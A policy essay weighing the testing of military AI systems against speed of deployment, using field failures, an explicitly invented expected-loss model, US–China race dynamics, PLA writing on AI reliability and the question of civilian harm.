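The UK Ministry of Defence argued in 2022 that safety is part of delivering a capability. Many of these failures support that view, because a soldier cannot use a drone that fails to launch, even if it is delivered early.

During a ten-day US Army exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, servers overheated in temperatures near 43°C, and drone batteries ran down and would not recharge, according to Report's *WSJ* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. Drones also lost contact with their operators behind mountain ridges. It was better for the Army to learn this in an exercise, because in a desert war its units would have lost their drones and their network while under attack.

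Troops stop using tools they distrust. Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because jamming kept cutting their communications, according to RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril says its drones struck a significant number of Russian targets. Even if the company fixes the fault, it has to persuade soldiers who remember the first version to trust the new one.

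Allies can also refuse to connect to a system. If a rushed American tool failed the UK's check on foreign AI, for example, British staff in a joint headquarters could not use it. It is unconfirmed whether an ally has refused a system for this reason.

An enemy can also exploit hidden faults. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that adversaries can corrupt data or manipulate models without firing a shot. The danger grows with the number of systems running the same model. If an enemy finds a paint pattern that hides a truck from one drone's vision software, the pattern will work against all 10,000 drones that use that software. Khlaaf and Myers West argue on similar grounds that weaker safety standards could put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

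### A simple model of delay

A small calculation shows when these arguments for testing outweigh the case for speed. All its numbers are invented, and a unit of loss or benefit can stand for anything the army values, such as soldiers' lives. Testing for *d* months pays if:

fall in failure probability × loss from failure > *d* × monthly benefit of early use

Suppose six months of testing would reduce the chance that a targeting tool fails badly from 20% to 5%, and that such a failure would do 100 units of harm. Testing then reduces the expected harm by 0.15 × 100 = 15 units. If early use is worth 2 units a month, the delay loses 12 units of benefit and testing is worthwhile. If early use is worth 3 units a month, the delay loses 18 and the army should use the tool now. The break-even point is 2.5 units a month.

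An army does not have to choose between six months and nothing, however. Common faults show up first, so the first month might lower the chance of failure to 10%, and the other five months might lower it only to 5%. With early use worth 3 a month:

| Months of testing | Chance of failure | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
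| 6 | 5% | 15 | 18 | −3 |

One month is the best of the three choices, and would be even if early use were worth only 2 a month. A short test may therefore be worth running even when a commander has good reason to reject a six-month one.

The US Department of Defense already runs short tests of this kind. From 24 August to 2 September 2026, 14 drone manufacturers in its Drone Dominance programme flew against jamming equipment from three companies, some of them Ukrainian, at a base in Colorado. The Department plans to hold such trials every six months and buy from the best performers, according to LB.ua's *РЕБ української Phantom Defense випробували у США в межах програми Drone Dominance* (2026). Much of this account comes from one of the jamming companies. Resistance to jamming is also easier to test than the ability to tell fighters from civilians, but ten days was long enough for a fairly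 realistic trial.

The 20% is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody knows how often an untested tool will fail. If the supplier claimed that the chance was only 8%, testing would appear to avoid a loss of just 3, and the army would skip the six-month test even if early use were worth only 1 a month. It would be relying on the supplier's optimistic claim, which only the test could have corrected.

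### Office software, targeting tools and nuclear command

The right choice also depends on what the system does. These examples assume six months of testing:

| System | Chance of failure before and after testing | Loss from failure | Expected loss avoided | Monthly benefit | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that drafts travel forms | 20%, 5% | 10 | 1.5 | 2 | 12 | Use now |
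| Targeting tool in a quiet period | 20%, 5% | 100 | 15 | 2 | 12 | Test |
| Targeting tool under attack | 20%, 5% | 100 | 15 | 3 | 18 | Use now, or test briefly |
| Tool that judges whether a nuclear attack has begun | 0.10%, 0.09% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 3 | 18 | Test, and probably never use |

Hegseth's rule makes sense for the chatbot. Staff can correct a wrong travel form, and their complaints will improve the tool faster than laboratory testing would.

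The targeting tool is a close call, and the answer depends on the military situation. A month's delay does much more harm under attack than in peacetime, when the tool would mostly be used in exercises. Peacetime is therefore the best time to test, though nobody knows how long it will last. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, makes a related case for reform before a major war, warning that an army forced to adapt under fire risks either fielding unvalidated systems or losing tempo to its enemy. That warning supports building simulators and hiring testers now rather than cutting them.

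For nuclear command, testing is worthwhile even though it lowers the chance of failure by only 0.01 percentage points, to 0.09%. But the remaining risk still means an expected loss of 900, while ten years of use would bring a benefit of only 360. The army should therefore leave the decision to people, unless they would make the same mistake more often than the tool. The formula alone would not show this, because it compares using a tool now with using it later and leaves out never using it. Governments are interested in this use of AI. Yuan (2026), for example, reviews Chinese work on AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

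### When each side's haste provokes the other's

In arguing for speed, Hegseth assumes that rivals are hurrying too. Suppose two countries are each developing the targeting tool, and each must choose between six months of testing and none. Early use is worth 2 a month to a country if its rival is still testing, and 3 a month if the rival is already using its tool, because the country then has to catch up.

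Hurrying adds an expected loss of 15 for each country. If a country expects the other to test, the benefit of hurrying is only 12, so it will test too. If it expects the other to hurry, the benefit is 18, so it will also hurry. Either pattern can last, but if both hurry, each accepts the extra loss and neither gets ahead. The outcome depends on what each country believes about the other, and those beliefs can be wrong.

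Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the Lawfare podcast that Americans worry about China catching up, while people in China worry that they are still behind and that the gap may be widening. If both countries think they are losing, both have a reason to cut testing, and each can justify its own haste by pointing to the other's. Annett and Giordano add that competition can make institutions less willing to evaluate systems thoroughly.

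A rival's haste is also a weaker reason to hurry than it seems. If the rival's tool fails often, the rival has gained little by using it early, and a country that rushes to match its schedule may end up with an unreliable tool too.

CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers, defence engineers and academics. Several of these experts doubted that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, could build trustworthy AI, and they appeared worried about the PLA's weak testing practices. Many also feared that AI in China or the United States could cause unintended escalation. CSET advised Washington to keep its lead while limiting the impulse to race towards "unpredictable, unproven weapons systems".

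Those articles predate most of today's language models, but newer research supports the same conclusion. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles and found that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise that AI may create weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) counts articles in the PLA's official newspaper by keyword. Articles linking AI to the quality of its data rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. Contributors warn that a model with skewed training data may aim fire at secondary targets, and that narrow data produces models with a "high score, low ability". Articles stating that the human commander keeps the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in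 2025.

Articles in an official newspaper show what the PLA is willing to print, but they don't establish how well it tests its systems. Lim also cites research on thousands of Chinese procurement requests that shows the PLA is quickly developing prototypes for targeting, cyber operations and decision support. Lim himself worries that President Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers give their subordinates a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. Decision-support systems would then learn from false reports, though systems that rely on cameras or sonar would be less affected. He found no article in the newspaper that made this connection.

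The Chinese writing does not support the claim that only American officers worry about reliability, and it gives the two governments something practical to discuss. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* considers binding commitments unlikely but suggests that talks could help set minimum technical standards for decision-support systems. Even a limited exchange about test methods could be useful because, in the example, each country would test if it had good reason to believe the other would.

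### Harm to people who have no say

An army that uses this calculation has to decide whose losses to count. Suppose the loss of 100 covers only its own soldiers and missions, and a failure would also do 50 units of harm to civilians. Counting that harm raises the expected loss avoided by six months of testing from 15 to 22.5. If early use is worth 3 a month, the delay gives up 18, so testing is worth the delay only if the army counts the harm to civilians.

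The argument that safety makes an army stronger does not cover failures that mainly harm civilians. Commanders notice when a drone fails to launch, and they demand a better one. But a tool that regularly picks the wrong house can still help to win a battle, and its victims have no way to make the army replace it.

Civilians can benefit from speed, too. If Ukraine uses a half-tested interceptor over Kyiv, the interceptor might crash on the people it is meant to protect, but Russian drones are a much greater danger to them. They can also complain to their own government. This is probably the strongest case for putting speed first, because the people who bear the risk also get most of the benefit.

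When a foreign army tries out a half-tested targeting tool, families in the district bear the risk of its mistakes. They gain nothing from the army having the tool sooner, and they have no vote in the country that sent the army. The officials who accept the risk will probably never meet them. An army that claims its tool makes fewer mistakes than its analysts still needs a trial to show it.

The law of armed conflict also limits how much civilian harm an army can accept for the sake of speed. Attackers must verify targets even when acting faster would give them an advantage. The law does not specify how many months a targeting tool must be tested, but a commander who relies on one before anyone has measured how often it wrongly flags civilians as targets cannot know how far to trust its recommendations or how much checking each one needs.
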